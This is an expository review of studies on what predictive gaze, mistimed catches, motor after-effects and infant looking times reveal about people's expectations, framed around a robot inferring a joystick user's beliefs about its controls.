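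The landing place of such a saccade can show how fast the batter thinks the ball is. Suppose a bowler releases the ball horizontally from a height of two metres. Ignoring air resistance, it takes 0.64 seconds to reach the ground whatever its speed, so it bounces 12.8 metres away at 20 metres per second and 14.1 metres away at 22. A batter standing 17.7 metres from the bowler, with eyes 1.7 metres above the ground, has to look 19 degrees below the horizontal to see the slower ball bounce and 25 degrees to see the faster one. Even a mediocre eye tracker can distinguish these angles. But the bounce point also depends on the angle of release, so a batter who looks too close to the bowler may have underestimated the ball's speed or overestimated how steeply the bowler aimed it at the ground.

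Timing is harder to interpret. A batter who thinks the ball is fast should look at the bounce point sooner, because the ball will reach it sooner. But they may also look early because they worked out the ball's path quickly, or late because they preferred to keep following the ball.

The ball's bounciness affects its path only after it lands. If a ball hits the floor at a downward speed of 9 metres per second and rebounds at 60% of that speed, it will be 88 centimetres above the floor a fifth of a second later. If it rebounds at 80%, it will be 124 centimetres above the floor. To look where the ball will be just after the bounce, a player therefore has to look higher for a bouncier ball, and has to know how bouncy it is before it hits the floor.

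*Saccades to Future Ball Location Reveal Memory-Based Prediction in a Virtual-Reality Interception Task* (Diaz and colleagues, 2013) describes a virtual game of racquetball in which players' eyes jumped ahead of the ball to a point slightly above where it would bounce. When the researchers changed the ball's bounciness, players adjusted where they looked before the bounce. They could not see how bouncy a ball was until it hit the floor, so they must have relied on their memory of earlier balls.

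*An examination of active inference in autistic adults using immersive virtual reality* (Arthur, Harris and colleagues, 2021) used a similar game with 80 players, 26 of them autistic. Two thirds of the balls bounced normally and the rest unusually high. The odds of a normal ball stayed fixed in one condition and kept changing in the other. The timing and size of players' saccades before the bounce were much the same in both conditions. This is only weak evidence that saccades are insensitive to beliefs about bounciness, because the overall proportion of bouncy balls was also the same, and a player's best guess would have differed between conditions only from moment to moment.

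Two other measures did differ. When the odds kept changing, the non-autistic players looked slightly higher around the bounce point, but the evidence for this was weak because the data were only about twice as probable if there was a real difference as if there was none. When the odds were fixed, players' eyes followed normal balls more closely after the bounce than unusually bouncy ones. That gap shrank when the odds kept changing and players had less reason to expect a normal ball. An expectation may therefore show in how poorly the eyes track an unexpected ball after the bounce, even if the saccade before the bounce looks the same as usual.

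Expert players seem to look ahead more regularly than others. *The Head Tracks and Gaze Predicts* (Mann, Spratford and Abernethy, 2013) compared two of the world's best batters with two club players facing balls travelling at 120 kilometres per hour. Whenever the ball bounced well in front of them, the elite batters made two predictive saccades, first to the bounce point and then to the place where the bat would meet the ball. The club players nearly always looked to the bounce point but made the later saccade on only a quarter to a half of such balls. The later saccade reflects the batter's intention as well as an expectation about the ball's flight, because the batter chooses where to meet the ball.

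The sample was very small, and the analysis treated each ball as a separate observation even though many came from the same player. The tracker recorded only 25 frames a second, so the ball travelled 1.3 metres between frames. The researchers had to judge by eye from the footage whether a batter was looking at the bat when it hit the ball.

It is still unclear why players look ahead. The elite batters turned their heads with the ball so accurately that they could have kept it in view without moving their eyes. Mann and colleagues suggest that looking ahead may help batters follow the ball after the bounce, notice an odd bounce, or check a prediction against what happens. A player who looks ahead sees the ball only from the corner of the eye, and Vater and Mann used moving circles on a screen to test whether that is useful. Extra time to watch a circle this way did not improve people's judgements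 of when it would arrive, and following it continuously may have worked better. An observer doesn't need to know why batters look ahead to learn what they believe, because all three suggested purposes require the batter to have predicted where the ball will bounce.

### Collisions, imagined outcomes and upside-down videos

In ball games, the expected outcome usually happens, so a look at the right place could come from a correct belief or from long practice. *Causality Attribution Biases Oculomotor Responses* (Badler, Lefèvre and Missal, 2010) tested a case in which people's expectations were wrong. Participants watched one object strike another and set a target moving. The target moved equally often in the direction a real collision would have sent it and in a different direction, but participants still made more predictive eye movements in the direction that fitted the collision. The bias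 shrank or disappeared when the target started a tenth of a second late or when the researchers removed the object in the middle. Both changes make the movement look less like the result of an impact.

This is close to what an observer of the joystick user would hope to see. Participants' eye movements favoured an outcome that the true dynamics did not, and the error matched a recognisable belief about how objects behave. If asked, though, participants might have said that both directions were equally likely.

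People also look at outcomes that they know did not happen. In *Eye-Tracking Causality*, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues (2017) showed participants clips of two billiard balls colliding near a gate and asked whether one ball had caused the other to go through the gate or prevented it from doing so. Participants often looked along the path that the second ball would have taken without the collision. Participants who only had to say where the ball ended up did this less. These looks are good evidence that people can work out what a ball would do in circumstances that never arise. However, a joystick user who understands the controls may likewise look at the shelf while thinking about where the hand would have gone in the other mode, and an observer could easily mistake this look for a sign of a false belief.

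Sometimes people expect only that something might happen. Roth, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze Behavior Reveals Expectations of Potential Scene Changes*, showed 20 adults ordinary photographs, and videos that stayed frozen for a while. The still images were identical in both cases, but people who thought they were watching a video looked more often at the parts of the scene likely to change, especially just before movement might begin. If the same is true when people watch robots, a user may look at cup B because the arm could move there, without thinking that it will.

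In *Visual predictions, neural oscillations and naïve physics*, Saurels, Hohaia and colleagues (2021) turned videos upside down to try to make people's knowledge of gravity useless. Thirty people watched 80 basketball clips, once upright and once inverted, following the ball with their eyes and predicting whether the final shot would go in. Their gaze trailed the ball by an average of 104 milliseconds in upright clips and 153 milliseconds in inverted ones. They also predicted upright shots more accurately, and the people whose tracking towards the end of the clip worsened most with inversion tended to be those whose predictions worsened most.

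The result is compatible with a model of gravity that helps the eyes keep up with the ball, but inversion also makes the players' bodies harder to recognise. Their movements help viewers predict where the ball will go next. Gaze also lagged behind the ball in both versions. A shorter lag may reflect better prediction, but it is much more ambiguous evidence than a look at a place the ball has not yet reached.

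### A habit, a visual rule or a model

A person can look at the right place in advance without understanding how objects move. They may look where the target went on similar occasions out of habit, or follow a visual rule, such as looking a fixed distance ahead of anything that moves. But someone with a model of the dynamics can combine what they know about speed, direction and bounciness to predict an outcome they have never seen.

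Most of the experiments count against either habit or a visual rule as the explanation for predictive gaze, but not both. Kowler's participants looked towards the open branch whatever had happened on recent trials, which is difficult to explain by habit, but they might have followed a visual rule such as looking away from barriers. Diaz and colleagues' players adjusted to a property they could not see, so a rule based on the ball's visible flight is not enough to explain where they looked. But they might have got used to looking higher after a few high bounces.

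Ekladuce, Langridge and Marotta (2026), in *Anticipatory gaze in a reaching-and-grasping task when target movement direction is uncertain*, describe an earlier experiment in which a target usually appeared on the opposite side from last time. People moved their eyes to the opposite side in advance, so they were not just repeating their last look out of habit. They had learned the pattern, though they could have done so without knowing what produced it.

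The collision experiment is the hardest to explain without a model, because nothing during the session favoured the direction in which people looked. But everyone has seen thousands of collisions, which could also produce a habit. A better test would teach people to use an unfamiliar device and then put them in a situation they have never encountered. People with a model should look at the right place on the first attempt, while those with only a habit would need practice.

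For the joystick user, the difference between habit and belief often does not matter. If they look at the shelf because the last twenty pushes raised the hand, the habit is still a good guide to what they expect from the next push. It becomes misleading when it differs from what they believe. A user who has just switched to the sliding mode, and knows it, may still glance at the shelf, and an observer would then wrongly conclude that the user was mistaken. Such glances are likely soon after a change of mode because eye movements tend to depend on the last few trials.

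Eye movements can also differ from what people report. Ardasheva and Montagnini (2026), in *Motion direction biases around the clock*, showed 21 people clouds of dots in which only 5%, 15% or 40% of the dots moved in a common direction. Participants followed the movement with their eyes and then drew its direction with a mouse. In one session, all 16 possible directions were equally common. In another, the motion was to the right in about 60% of trials, and in the remaining session it was up and to the left in about 60%.

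When most movements were to the right, participants' eyes drifted faster to the right before they could have responded to the dots (t(20) = 3.88, p = 0.0009). When most were up and to the left, their eyes did not drift reliably faster in that direction (p = 0.15). But when participants misjudged a faint movement, they were less likely to draw it in the frequent direction than in the session where all directions were equally common. On individual trials, the direction of the drift was almost uncorrelated with the direction they drew (0.00 to 0.06).

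Ardasheva and Montagnini consider it possible that the eyes and conscious judgement rely on different expectations, but they also suggest that both may use the same expectation in different ways. Participants drew what they thought they had seen, not what they had expected. Someone who expects a rightward movement and sees only a confusing flicker may reasonably decide that it was probably something else, since they would have recognised the usual movement. The drift could therefore be a fair measure of expectation but useless for predicting how a person will judge an unclear outcome.

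### From averages to single looks

Nearly all these results are averages over many trials, but a robot may have to judge a single push. Pasturel and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how well one trial of anticipatory pursuit would distinguish people's expectations. The estimate assumes that people's probability estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the variation in drift they do not explain follows a bell curve. One trial would then be enough, about 90% of the time, to tell a person who thinks a rightward movement 90% likely from one who thinks it 10% likely. If the two people thought it 70% and 30% likely, the success rate would fall to about 74%. A typical trial would give a likelihood ratio of about 26 to 1 for the first pair and only 2.3 to 1 for the second.

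Those figures come from people who kept their heads on a chin rest and watched a target that could move in only two directions, while a tracker took 1,000 samples a second. The researchers also discarded about 8% of trials, and Carneiro Morita and colleagues discarded 12% to 26%, depending on the experiment. An eye that drifts at 2.5 degrees per second for a tenth of a second turns only a quarter of a degree, and a tracker that takes 30 samples a second would record it about three times. Anticipatory pursuit is therefore unlikely to be much use with a robot arm, whose user moves their head and has several objects to look at.

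Small shifts in gaze are just as hard to read from single trials. Ekladuce and colleagues asked 50 people to reach for and grasp a grey rectangle on a screen. The rectangle stayed still for two and a half seconds and then moved left or right. Both directions were equally likely in the first block of trials, but in the next two blocks the rectangle moved in the same direction on 75% of trials. While the rectangle was still, participants' average gaze was 0.12 centimetres from its midline in the first 75% block and 0.44 centimetres in the second (F(1,48) = 15.84, p < 0.001). The abstract and discussion describe this as a growing shift towards the expected side, although one sentence in the results puts the later gaze on the other side of the midline.

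The shift was barely larger than the tracker's average error of 0.32 centimetres. Averaging over many trials can reveal such a small shift, but nobody could see it in a single look. It also varied between people. If participants' averages followed a bell curve, their spread of 0.71 centimetres implies that about a quarter showed no shift towards the expected side in the second block. Still, the shift seemed to help, since people who looked further towards the expected side needed a smaller saccade to catch up with the rectangle once it moved.

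People look much further ahead when they are sure of what will happen. In an earlier experiment that Ekladuce and colleagues describe, the target started at one edge of the screen, so its direction was obvious. Participants looked about seven centimetres ahead of it before it moved. This distance is many times the tracker's error, and an observer could easily see it in one look.

Fixations on well-separated places are also easy to interpret, but not everyone makes them. Arthur, Vine and colleagues (2024), in *The role of prediction and visual tracking strategies during manual interception*, had 41 people hit virtual balls that came from one of two places 21.5 degrees apart. Before the ball appeared, 22 of them mostly looked at one place or the other. The other 19 mostly kept their eyes in the middle and relied on peripheral vision. Yet they too were less successful when the ball came from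 the less likely side, which suggests that they had expectations that their gaze did not reveal, and that a central gaze is not good evidence that a person expects nothing in particular.

The experiment also offers little evidence that an observer can judge a person's predictions from their performance. People who looked to one side in advance hit about as many balls when they had chosen the correct side as when they had chosen the wrong one (t(21) = 0.08, p = 0.94). Combined, measures of how closely people's eyes followed the ball in flight explained at most 2% of the variation in success. A person can predict correctly and miss because their hand is late, or predict wrongly and still have time to recover.

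When some people keep their eyes in the middle, the robot gets evidence less often, but each look ahead is still equally strong evidence. Suppose that half of joystick users look ahead, and that those who do look at the cup they expect the hand to reach 80% of the time and at the other cup 20% of the time. The other half look at neither cup. If mistaken users expect the hand to reach cup B and informed users expect it to reach the other cup, the probability of a look at cup B is 0.4 for a mistaken user and 0.1 for an informed one. The likelihood ratio is 4, the same as if everyone looked ahead. If the user looks at neither cup, the ratio is 1, which gives the robot no evidence either way. These ratios assume that mistaken and informed users are equally likely to look ahead. If users who are unsure of the controls tend to keep their eyes on the robot's hand, for example, the absence of a look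 also becomes evidence, and the robot needs information about how unsure users behave to interpret it.

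## Experiments on mistimed actions and corrections

When someone catches a dropped ball, their arm muscles tense before it reaches the hand. If an experimenter abruptly stops the ball 11 centimetres above the hand, the muscles stay active anyway, because the person has prepared for the impact. Many actions have to start before the outcome arrives, so their timing and force depend on a prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the error in the action shows how it was wrong. For example, someone who closes their hand too early probably expected the ball sooner.

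As in the eye-movement experiments, nearly everyone has the same goal, so differences in timing are more likely to come from what people expect than from what they want.

### Balls that fall too slowly or too fast

Gravity suits these experiments because everyone has seen falling objects speed up all their lives, and an experimenter can violate that expectation. Astronauts on the Neurolab space shuttle mission caught a ball that moved down towards the hand at a constant 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 metres per second. *Gravity as a Strong Prior* (Jörges and López-Moliner, 2017) reports that the astronauts began to move earlier, relative to the ball's arrival, than they did on Earth.

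The astronauts started moving early, and they also began to rotate the forearm and then reversed the rotation before the catch. The reversal looks more like a response to finding that the ball was late than like a precaution. Their movements became smoother over the mission but still began too early on day 15. *Visual gravitational motion and the vestibular system in humans* adds that people can judge a constant speed well by eye, and time their movements well when a target moves horizontally. If the astronauts had relied only on what they saw, they should have learned to time this ball too.

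A believed acceleration can be converted into an expected arrival time. Jörges and López-Moliner (2019), in *Earth-Gravity Congruent Motion Facilitates Ocular Control for Pursuit of Parabolic Trajectories*, used the standard formula for a falling object:

t = [−v + √(v² + 2ad)] / a

Here v is the ball's downward speed when the person last saw it, d is the distance it still has to fall, and a is the acceleration the person assumes. If a ball disappears from view at 10 metres per second with 10 metres left to fall, and gravity no longer acts on it, it will arrive after 1 second. Someone who assumes normal gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, expects it after 0.735 seconds and will respond 265 milliseconds early. If gravity has doubled instead and the ball has 19.8 metres left to fall, it will also arrive after 1 second, but the same person expects it after 1.23 seconds and will respond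 about 230 milliseconds late.

Bosco, Delle Monache and Lacquaniti (2012), in *Catching What We Can't See*, ran an experiment much like this example. Twenty-four people watched a simulated baseball fly high across a screen, used a mouse to move a picture of a fielder underneath it, and pressed a button when they thought it had reached the fielder's hand. On some trials, gravity vanished or doubled during the ball's descent. The ball stayed visible in one session, while in the other it disappeared for the last 0.75 to 1.25 seconds, after participants had seen half a second of the altered motion. Half of the participants did a first experiment without feedback, and the rest did a second with feedback. The table gives the average timing errors for both experiments.

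| Gravity late in the flight | Ball visible | Ball out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 and 30 ms early | 383 and 390 ms early |
| Normal | 25 ms early and on time | 118 and 121 ms early |
| Double | 22 and 3 ms early | 65 and 55 ms late |

When the ball was out of sight, the errors differed between conditions as the formula predicts. But participants also responded about 120 milliseconds early to balls under normal gravity, so a belief in normal gravity cannot explain the whole error with weightless balls. They responded about 270 milliseconds earlier without gravity than with normal gravity, and about 180 milliseconds later when gravity was doubled.

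The early responses to normal balls came mostly from people who had watched the visible balls a month before. This group responded too early to normal balls and almost on time when gravity doubled, as if they had come to expect stronger gravity. The others were close to on time with normal balls and late when gravity doubled. If the experienced group did expect stronger gravity, they should also have responded earlier than the others to weightless balls. In the worked example, someone who believed that gravity had doubled would respond to the weightless ball 379 milliseconds early instead of 265. But the two groups did not differ reliably on weightless balls, so no single believed acceleration explains the experienced group's responses, although with 12 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

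It is also risky to infer a belief from a single response. If the person in the example habitually presses 50 milliseconds early, an observer who does not know this will infer a believed acceleration of 13.4 m/s² instead of 9.81. Such habits seem common. Bosco and colleagues' standard errors imply that participants' average errors with normal balls had a standard deviation of about 200 milliseconds in the first experiment and 140 in the second. An observer therefore needs to know how a person times ordinary events before interpreting how they time an unusual one.

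*Determining mean and standard deviation of the strong gravity prior through simulations* uses many responses to infer what people believe about gravity. The simulations matched people's variability best when believed gravity varied by about a fifth of its normal value. In the worked example, that much variation changes the expected arrival time by only about 30 milliseconds, too little to detect in one button press.

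Smaller changes in gravity produce smaller errors. In *Visuomotor Interactions and Perceptual Judgments in Virtual Reality*, 16 people hit balls that rolled down a slope and then fell through the air. Their hits were 85 to 89 milliseconds early at half gravity and 47 to 59 milliseconds late at double gravity. In the 2019 experiment by Jörges and López-Moliner, ten people judged when a ball would return to its starting height. Compared with normal gravity, they responded 50 milliseconds earlier at 0.7 times normal gravity and 40 milliseconds later at 1.3 times. The formula predicted the median errors well when the ball disappeared early, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.31 with the individual responses.

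People sometimes seem to leave acceleration out of their predictions. Joerges, Wessels and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Gravitational Self-Motion*, note that people tend to extrapolate a vanished object's motion from its last visible speed, so they respond late when it is speeding up. A late response to a falling ball could therefore mean that the person believes gravity is weak, or that they didn't include gravity in the prediction.

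Better timing also does not always mean that someone's beliefs have improved. Jörges and López-Moliner's 2017 review describes training in which people punched balls that descended at constant speed. Their timing improved within five or six trials, then stopped improving while they were still too early. If they had come to expect less acceleration, their timing with normally falling balls should have got worse, but it did not. They may instead have learned to wait as long as possible before moving, which left less of the ball's path to predict.

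### Catching without a forecast

Many researchers doubt that people need to predict a ball's arrival to catch it. They argue that a catcher reaches the right place by continually adjusting to what is visible now, without knowing in advance where or when the ball will arrive.

Aguado and López-Moliner (2021), in *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories*, describe the best-known version, which concerns a baseball fielder running to catch a high ball. Suppose the ball leaves from eye level at a distance D and comes down at the fielder's eyes after a time T. Ignoring air resistance, its height at time t is gt(T − t)/2 and its remaining horizontal distance is D(T − t)/T. Dividing the first by the second gives the tangent of the angle at which the fielder has to look up:

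tan(angle) = gTt / 2D

This grows at a steady rate. If the growth speeds up, the ball will land behind the fielder, and if it slows down, the ball will fall short. A fielder who runs so that the growth stays steady will end up in the right place, however strong gravity is.

Ledouit, Casanova and colleagues (2013), in *Prospective Control in Catching*, found evidence for this kind of steering in hand movements. Five people slid a stylus sideways along the bottom of a screen to meet balls coming down it. Some balls started from different places but took the same time to reach the same point, so a person who predicted only where and when the ball would arrive should have moved the same way for all of them. Instead, the stylus's position 400 milliseconds before the ball arrived depended on where the ball had started. Other researchers had suggested that people misjudge where slanting paths lead.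 Ledouit and colleagues measured these misjudgements with still lines and bent the balls' paths slightly to cancel them, but the effect remained.

The balls in that experiment stayed in view for 1 to 1.6 seconds, long enough for people to guide their movements by watching them. Bosco's participants also made only small errors when they could see the ball throughout. The two accounts are hard to tell apart in these conditions, because a person who predicts can also keep updating the prediction. Aguado and López-Moliner cite simulations in which the two strategies produced the same behaviour as long as the catcher kept watching the ball. They also describe an experiment in which catchers changed course when the ball suddenly did, which either account can explain.

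Hiding the ball is a better test of whether a person forecasts its motion. A person without a forecast could only continue the last visible motion, which would have been correct for a weightless ball, but Bosco and colleagues' participants were nearly 0.4 seconds early. Experiments with balls that come straight at the face provide similar evidence. If such a ball moves at constant speed, dividing the size of its image by the rate at which the image grows gives the time to contact, so a person using this rule needs no knowledge of gravity. *Interception of vertically approaching objects* reports that people's timing with weightless balls depended on how long the ball had been moving, which the rule does not readily explain. But an earlier experiment of the same kind found the highest success rates with constant-speed balls, possibly because they were moving more slowly when they arrived.

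Another possible test is to vary gravity without telling the fielder. *The predictive outfielder* describes a virtual-reality version in which gravity and ball size were normal, 10% above normal or 10% below, and flights lasted about 3.5 seconds. By the formula above, a fielder who assumed normal gravity and calculated the flight time from the growth of the angle would expect a 3.5-second flight to last 3.85 seconds when gravity was 10% stronger. A fielder who only kept the angle growing at a steady rate would not make this error.

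A person using a robot arm can often steer it by sight, pushing the joystick to close the gap they see between the robot's hand and a cup. The movement will look skilful even if they have a poor idea of what each push does. Their beliefs about the controls are more likely to show in the first push after a change of mode, before they have seen its effect.

### Taking a force away

In 1994 Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi published an experiment in which people held the handle of a robot arm and reached for targets. The robot pushed on the hand with a force that depended on the hand's speed and direction. At first the force bent people's reaches, but with practice the reaches became nearly straight again.

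People could have reached straight either by predicting the force or by stiffening their arms to resist pushes from any direction. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers switched the force off on some trials without warning, and people's hands veered roughly the opposite way from their first errors. Suppose the robot pushes to the right with 10 newtons for every metre per second of hand speed. A person who reaches at 0.4 metres per second and expects this will push left with 4 newtons, so if the robot does not push, the hand goes left. Someone who had only stiffened their arm would still reach straight ahead. The after-effect therefore indicates the direction of the expected force and, roughly, its strength.

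After-effects are also especially useful for separating what a person expects from what they want. *Cerebellum, Predictions and Errors* (Popa and Ebner, 2019) describes an experiment in which people moved a cursor that travelled at a fixed angle to their hand's movement. The experimenters told them to aim to one side of the target to compensate, and the cursor hit the target immediately. Over the next trials, their accuracy got worse. Part of their motor learning was responding to the difference between where they had aimed and where the cursor went, even though the cursor was going where they wanted. If reward had driven this learning, it should have stopped once they were hitting the target.

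The same experiment shows that one person can hold two expectations about an action. Participants knew that the cursor would go off at an angle and could say where they were aiming, while their hands adapted separately and more slowly. An after-effect is evidence of the expectation behind this slower adaptation. A person whose hand veers off when the force disappears may still have known that the force might disappear.

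Matthew Golub, Byron Yu and Steven Chase estimated an internal model much more directly in 2015. Their monkeys used electrodes in the brain to move a cursor to targets, without needing to move their arms. Because the researchers had written the program that converted brain activity into cursor movement, they knew the true dynamics exactly. They estimated the monkeys' internal model by finding the dynamics under which the same brain activity would have sent the cursor straight to the target, allowing for the delay before the monkeys saw where it was. The mismatch between the estimated and true dynamics explained about 65% of the movement errors.

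Reddy and colleagues used the same strategy with Lunar Lander. It has the same weakness here, because any consistent difficulty in producing the right brain activity could also look like a false belief. People who handle an unfamiliar load, for instance, learn to tighten their grip at the right moment within a few trials but take many more to move the load along the intended path, so for a while they predict the load correctly but still move badly.

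### The delay, direction and size of a correction

A person who corrects a movement is responding to a difference between what they want and what they think will happen otherwise. If x* is where they want the hand to end up and x̂ is where they think it is heading, a simple model of the correction is:

c = K(x* − x̂)

K is the share of the difference that the person tries to remove at once. Suppose a robot's hand is moving straight towards a cup and the user nudges it 5 centimetres to the right. If K is 0.5, the user sees a difference of 10 centimetres. They may want the hand to stop 10 centimetres to the right of the cup, or they may want it to reach the cup and wrongly think it will miss by 10 centimetres on the left. As with the joystick push, an observer cannot tell which from the correction alone.

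Even when the observer knows what the user wants, the size of a correction is ambiguous, because K depends on both how much the error matters and how much effort it takes to fix. *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* (Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf, 2026) starts from the finding that visually guided decisions depend on both the desirability and the uncertainty of outcomes. The grip that people prepare before moving an object also depends on both. *Effect of Risks, Consequences, and Gravitational Priors on Sensorimotor Coordination* (Opsomer, Vandergooten and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard 11 astronauts gripped objects on Earth and in orbit. Their grip still showed the influence of gravity after months in space, but it depended on the object's kinetic energy as well as the load, which suggests that they gripped harder when a slip would have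 had worse consequences. A tight grip can therefore mean that someone expects a heavy load or that they badly want to avoid dropping it.

The delay between seeing and acting helps to establish what a person is correcting. According to *Filling gaps in visual motion for target capture* (Bosco, Delle Monache and colleagues, 2015), this delay can make the last 100 to 200 milliseconds of visual information useless for catching. A robot's hand moving at 20 centimetres per second travels 2 to 4 centimetres in that time. A correction that starts within that time after the hand goes off course is unlikely to be a response to seeing the error.

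Very fast corrections may also be weak evidence of what a person expects. In a balance experiment reported in *Perceiving instability*, Parr and Mills (2026) found that the early brain response and people's actual unsteadiness depended mainly on how hard the push was. People's expectations had more influence on how unsteady they felt.

A correction made partway through a movement can help to distinguish caution from a false belief. Hedrih (2026), in *New space station study reveals a hidden side effect of long-term microgravity*, reports that astronauts on the China Space Station took longer to reach for a target than they had on Earth. They began with too little force and made up for it later in the movement. They may have expected their arms to be easier to move than they were. Fast movements are awkward in weightlessness, so they might instead have been moving slowly on purpose, but that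 explanation fits less well because they would then have had less reason to add force halfway.

### Robots that take a push as a preference

When a person pushes on a moving robot arm, the usual response of the control software is to treat the push as a disturbance and return to the planned path. In 2017 Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey and colleagues proposed that the robot should learn from it instead. Their robot scores each path by features such as its height above the table, multiplied by weights that represent the person's preferences. After a push, it compares the path the person has produced with the one it had planned:

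new weights = old weights − α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

The weights here are penalties, and α sets how fast the robot learns. If the planned path averages 40 centimetres above the table and a push lowers it to 30, the penalty on height rises by 10α, and the robot carries the next cup lower. This saves the person from repeating the correction.

Someone who pushes the robot arm down may also tilt the cup without meaning to, so in 2018 Bajcsy and colleagues published a version of their method that changes only one weight after each push. In the same year, Andreea Bobu and colleagues described a robot that learns less from a push when none of its features explains the push well. Mengxi Li and colleagues (2021) interpret several corrections together, since people often need more than one to get what they want. None of these changes adds a variable for where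 the person thought the arm was going.

Suppose the arm will pass safely under a lamp, but the person thinks it will hit the lamp and pushes it down. The push is precise and fits the height feature perfectly, so neither safeguard from 2018 would stop the robot from learning to carry cups low everywhere. For illustration, assume that 20% of people prefer low paths, 10% only think the arm will hit the lamp, and 70% have neither reason to push. If the first two groups push down 60% of the time and the third 5% of the time, a push means a 56% chance that the person prefers low paths and a 28% chance that they misjudged the arm's path. A robot that didn't account for the second group would estimate a 77% chance that the person prefers low paths.

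Testing a path with no lamp nearby would distinguish the two explanations. Someone who prefers low paths should push the arm down there too, while someone who was only worried about the lamp should leave it alone. More pushes beside the same lamp would not help, because both explanations predict them.

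## Infant looking studies and their replications

Unlike adults, infants can't understand an instruction to catch a ball or a question about where they thought it would land, so developmental psychologists have long inferred what infants expect from where they look and for how long. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, infants see an event end in an expected or an unexpected way, and researchers time how long they look at each ending. In an anticipatory looking experiment, researchers record where infants look just before somebody acts. However, because researchers can't give infants a goal, infants are free to look at whatever interests them.

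### Longer looks at impossible events

In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman published a classic violation-of-expectation experiment. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, the screen swung all the way over, through the space where the box should have been. Infants looked longer at the impossible event, as expected if they believed the hidden box still existed and would block the screen.

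Novelty can hardly explain this, because the infants had just watched the full swing until it bored them. They also stopped preferring it when the researchers put the box beside the screen, out of its way. But a full swing contains more movement than a short one, and in 1999 Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer reported that infants looked longer at the full swing even without a box. They argued that infants simply like to watch things move.

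This kind of objection is hard to rule out. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* points out that an expected and an unexpected event have to look different, or infants could not tell them apart. Any such difference might be what holds their attention, and developmental psychologists still disagree about how often it does.

Researchers can check how appealing an ending is by showing it to infants who have no reason to find it odd. *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* used this check when testing whether infants expect one person to pursue contradictory goals. In the baseline condition, infants looked longer at an ending with two people than at one with a single person, probably because two people were more interesting. The experiment therefore tested whether contradictory goals changed that preference. They did, though the evidence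 was not strong (F(1,24) = 4.53, p = 0.044). Another control is to make both events familiar in advance. In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, infants saw one character help another push a boulder uphill and a third character push them back down, three times each, so neither helping nor hindering was new to them by the time of the test.

Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson (2015) studied what infants do after an event violates their expectations. Eleven-month-olds saw a ball roll down a ramp and behind a screen that hid part of a wall. When the experimenter removed the screen, the ball was either resting against the wall or on the far side of it, as if it had rolled through. The experimenter then showed the infants that the ball made a sound. Infants who had seen the ball pass through the wall learned to connect it with the sound, while those who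 had seen it stop showed no sign of doing so. When given the toys, infants who had seen the ball pass through the wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen a toy car float in mid-air tended to drop it.

A liking for movement would not explain why infants banged one toy and dropped the other. Their actions seemed to test the particular belief that the event had contradicted. They are also unlikely to have been disappointed, since a baby has little reason to care which side of a wall a ball ends up on. Actions might also help an observer of the joystick user. If the robot's hand goes the wrong way and the user immediately tries the mode button, the observer can tell more about which belief was wrong than from a long stare at the hand.

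Looking times are also easy to disturb. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, infants saw probable and improbable outcomes while an experimenter reacted with or without surprise. They usually looked longer at improbable outcomes when the experimenter was unsurprised. But this preference disappeared when the trials with a surprised experimenter came first, possibly because her reaction was so interesting in itself.

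### Looking ahead to someone else's mistake

Infants look ahead quite reliably when an action is simple. In *Perception of Individual and Joint Action in Infants and Adults*, infants watched videos of people stacking objects, and their eyes tended to reach the goal before the person's hand did. When one person acted alone, the average lead was 1.07 standard deviations above zero at 9 months and 1.97 at 12 months. If infants' averages followed a bell curve, about 86% of the 9-month-olds and 98% of the 12-month-olds looked ahead on average. When two people acted together, these percentages fell to about 68% and 84%.

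Predicting what someone will do is harder when they are mistaken. Suppose a child sees a toy moved while its owner is away. Until about age four, most children cannot say where the owner will look for it. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), in *Action Anticipation through Attribution of False Belief By Two-Year-Olds*, tested whether younger children would nonetheless look toward the place where a mistaken person would search.

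The children watched videos of a woman behind a panel with two windows and a box in front of each. In two practice trials, a puppet put a ball in one of the boxes, both windows lit up, and the woman reached through the window next to the ball. The test trials came in two versions:

- The puppet put the ball in the left box and moved it to the right one while the woman watched. She then turned away to attend to a ringing phone, and the puppet took the ball away. She should have expected to find it on the right.
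- The woman turned away when the ball was in the left box. The puppet moved it to the right box and then took it away. She should have expected to find it on the left.

The ball was gone by the time the woman turned back, so children could not get the answer right just by looking at the ball. When the windows lit up, 17 of 20 children looked first at the window where the woman should have expected the ball (p = 0.003). They looked at that window for an average of 956 milliseconds and at the other for 496. The result became one of the main pieces of evidence that children understand false beliefs long before they can talk about them.

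Later studies mostly failed to replicate this result. Kulke, Reiß and colleagues (2018), in *How robust are anticipatory looking measures of Theory of Mind?*, remade the videos and showed them to 460 children aged two to six. Of the 431 who looked at either window in time, 53.8% looked first at the correct one, which is not reliably better than chance (p = 0.12). Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) could not replicate anticipatory looking with 66 two-year-olds either.

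Kampis, Kármán and colleagues made the most direct replication attempt, reported in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021). The team included two of the original authors and used the original videos, except that a bell sound replaced the phone sound. They tested 160 children and analysed 49, of whom 22 looked first at the correct window. A replication atlas run by FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists three attempts to replicate the 2007 study, all as failures.

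The errors in these replications were partly systematic. In both versions of the test, the ball was last in the right-hand box, so a child who looked at its last location would be correct in the first version and wrong in the second. Kulke and colleagues found 58.6% correct first looks in the first version and 48.8% in the second. Kaltefleiter (2022) reports performance above chance in one version and below chance in the other. Kampis and colleagues found signs that children tended to look towards the side they had looked at in the last practice trial. Anyone who treated every look as a prediction would have mistaken both tendencies for children's beliefs about the woman.

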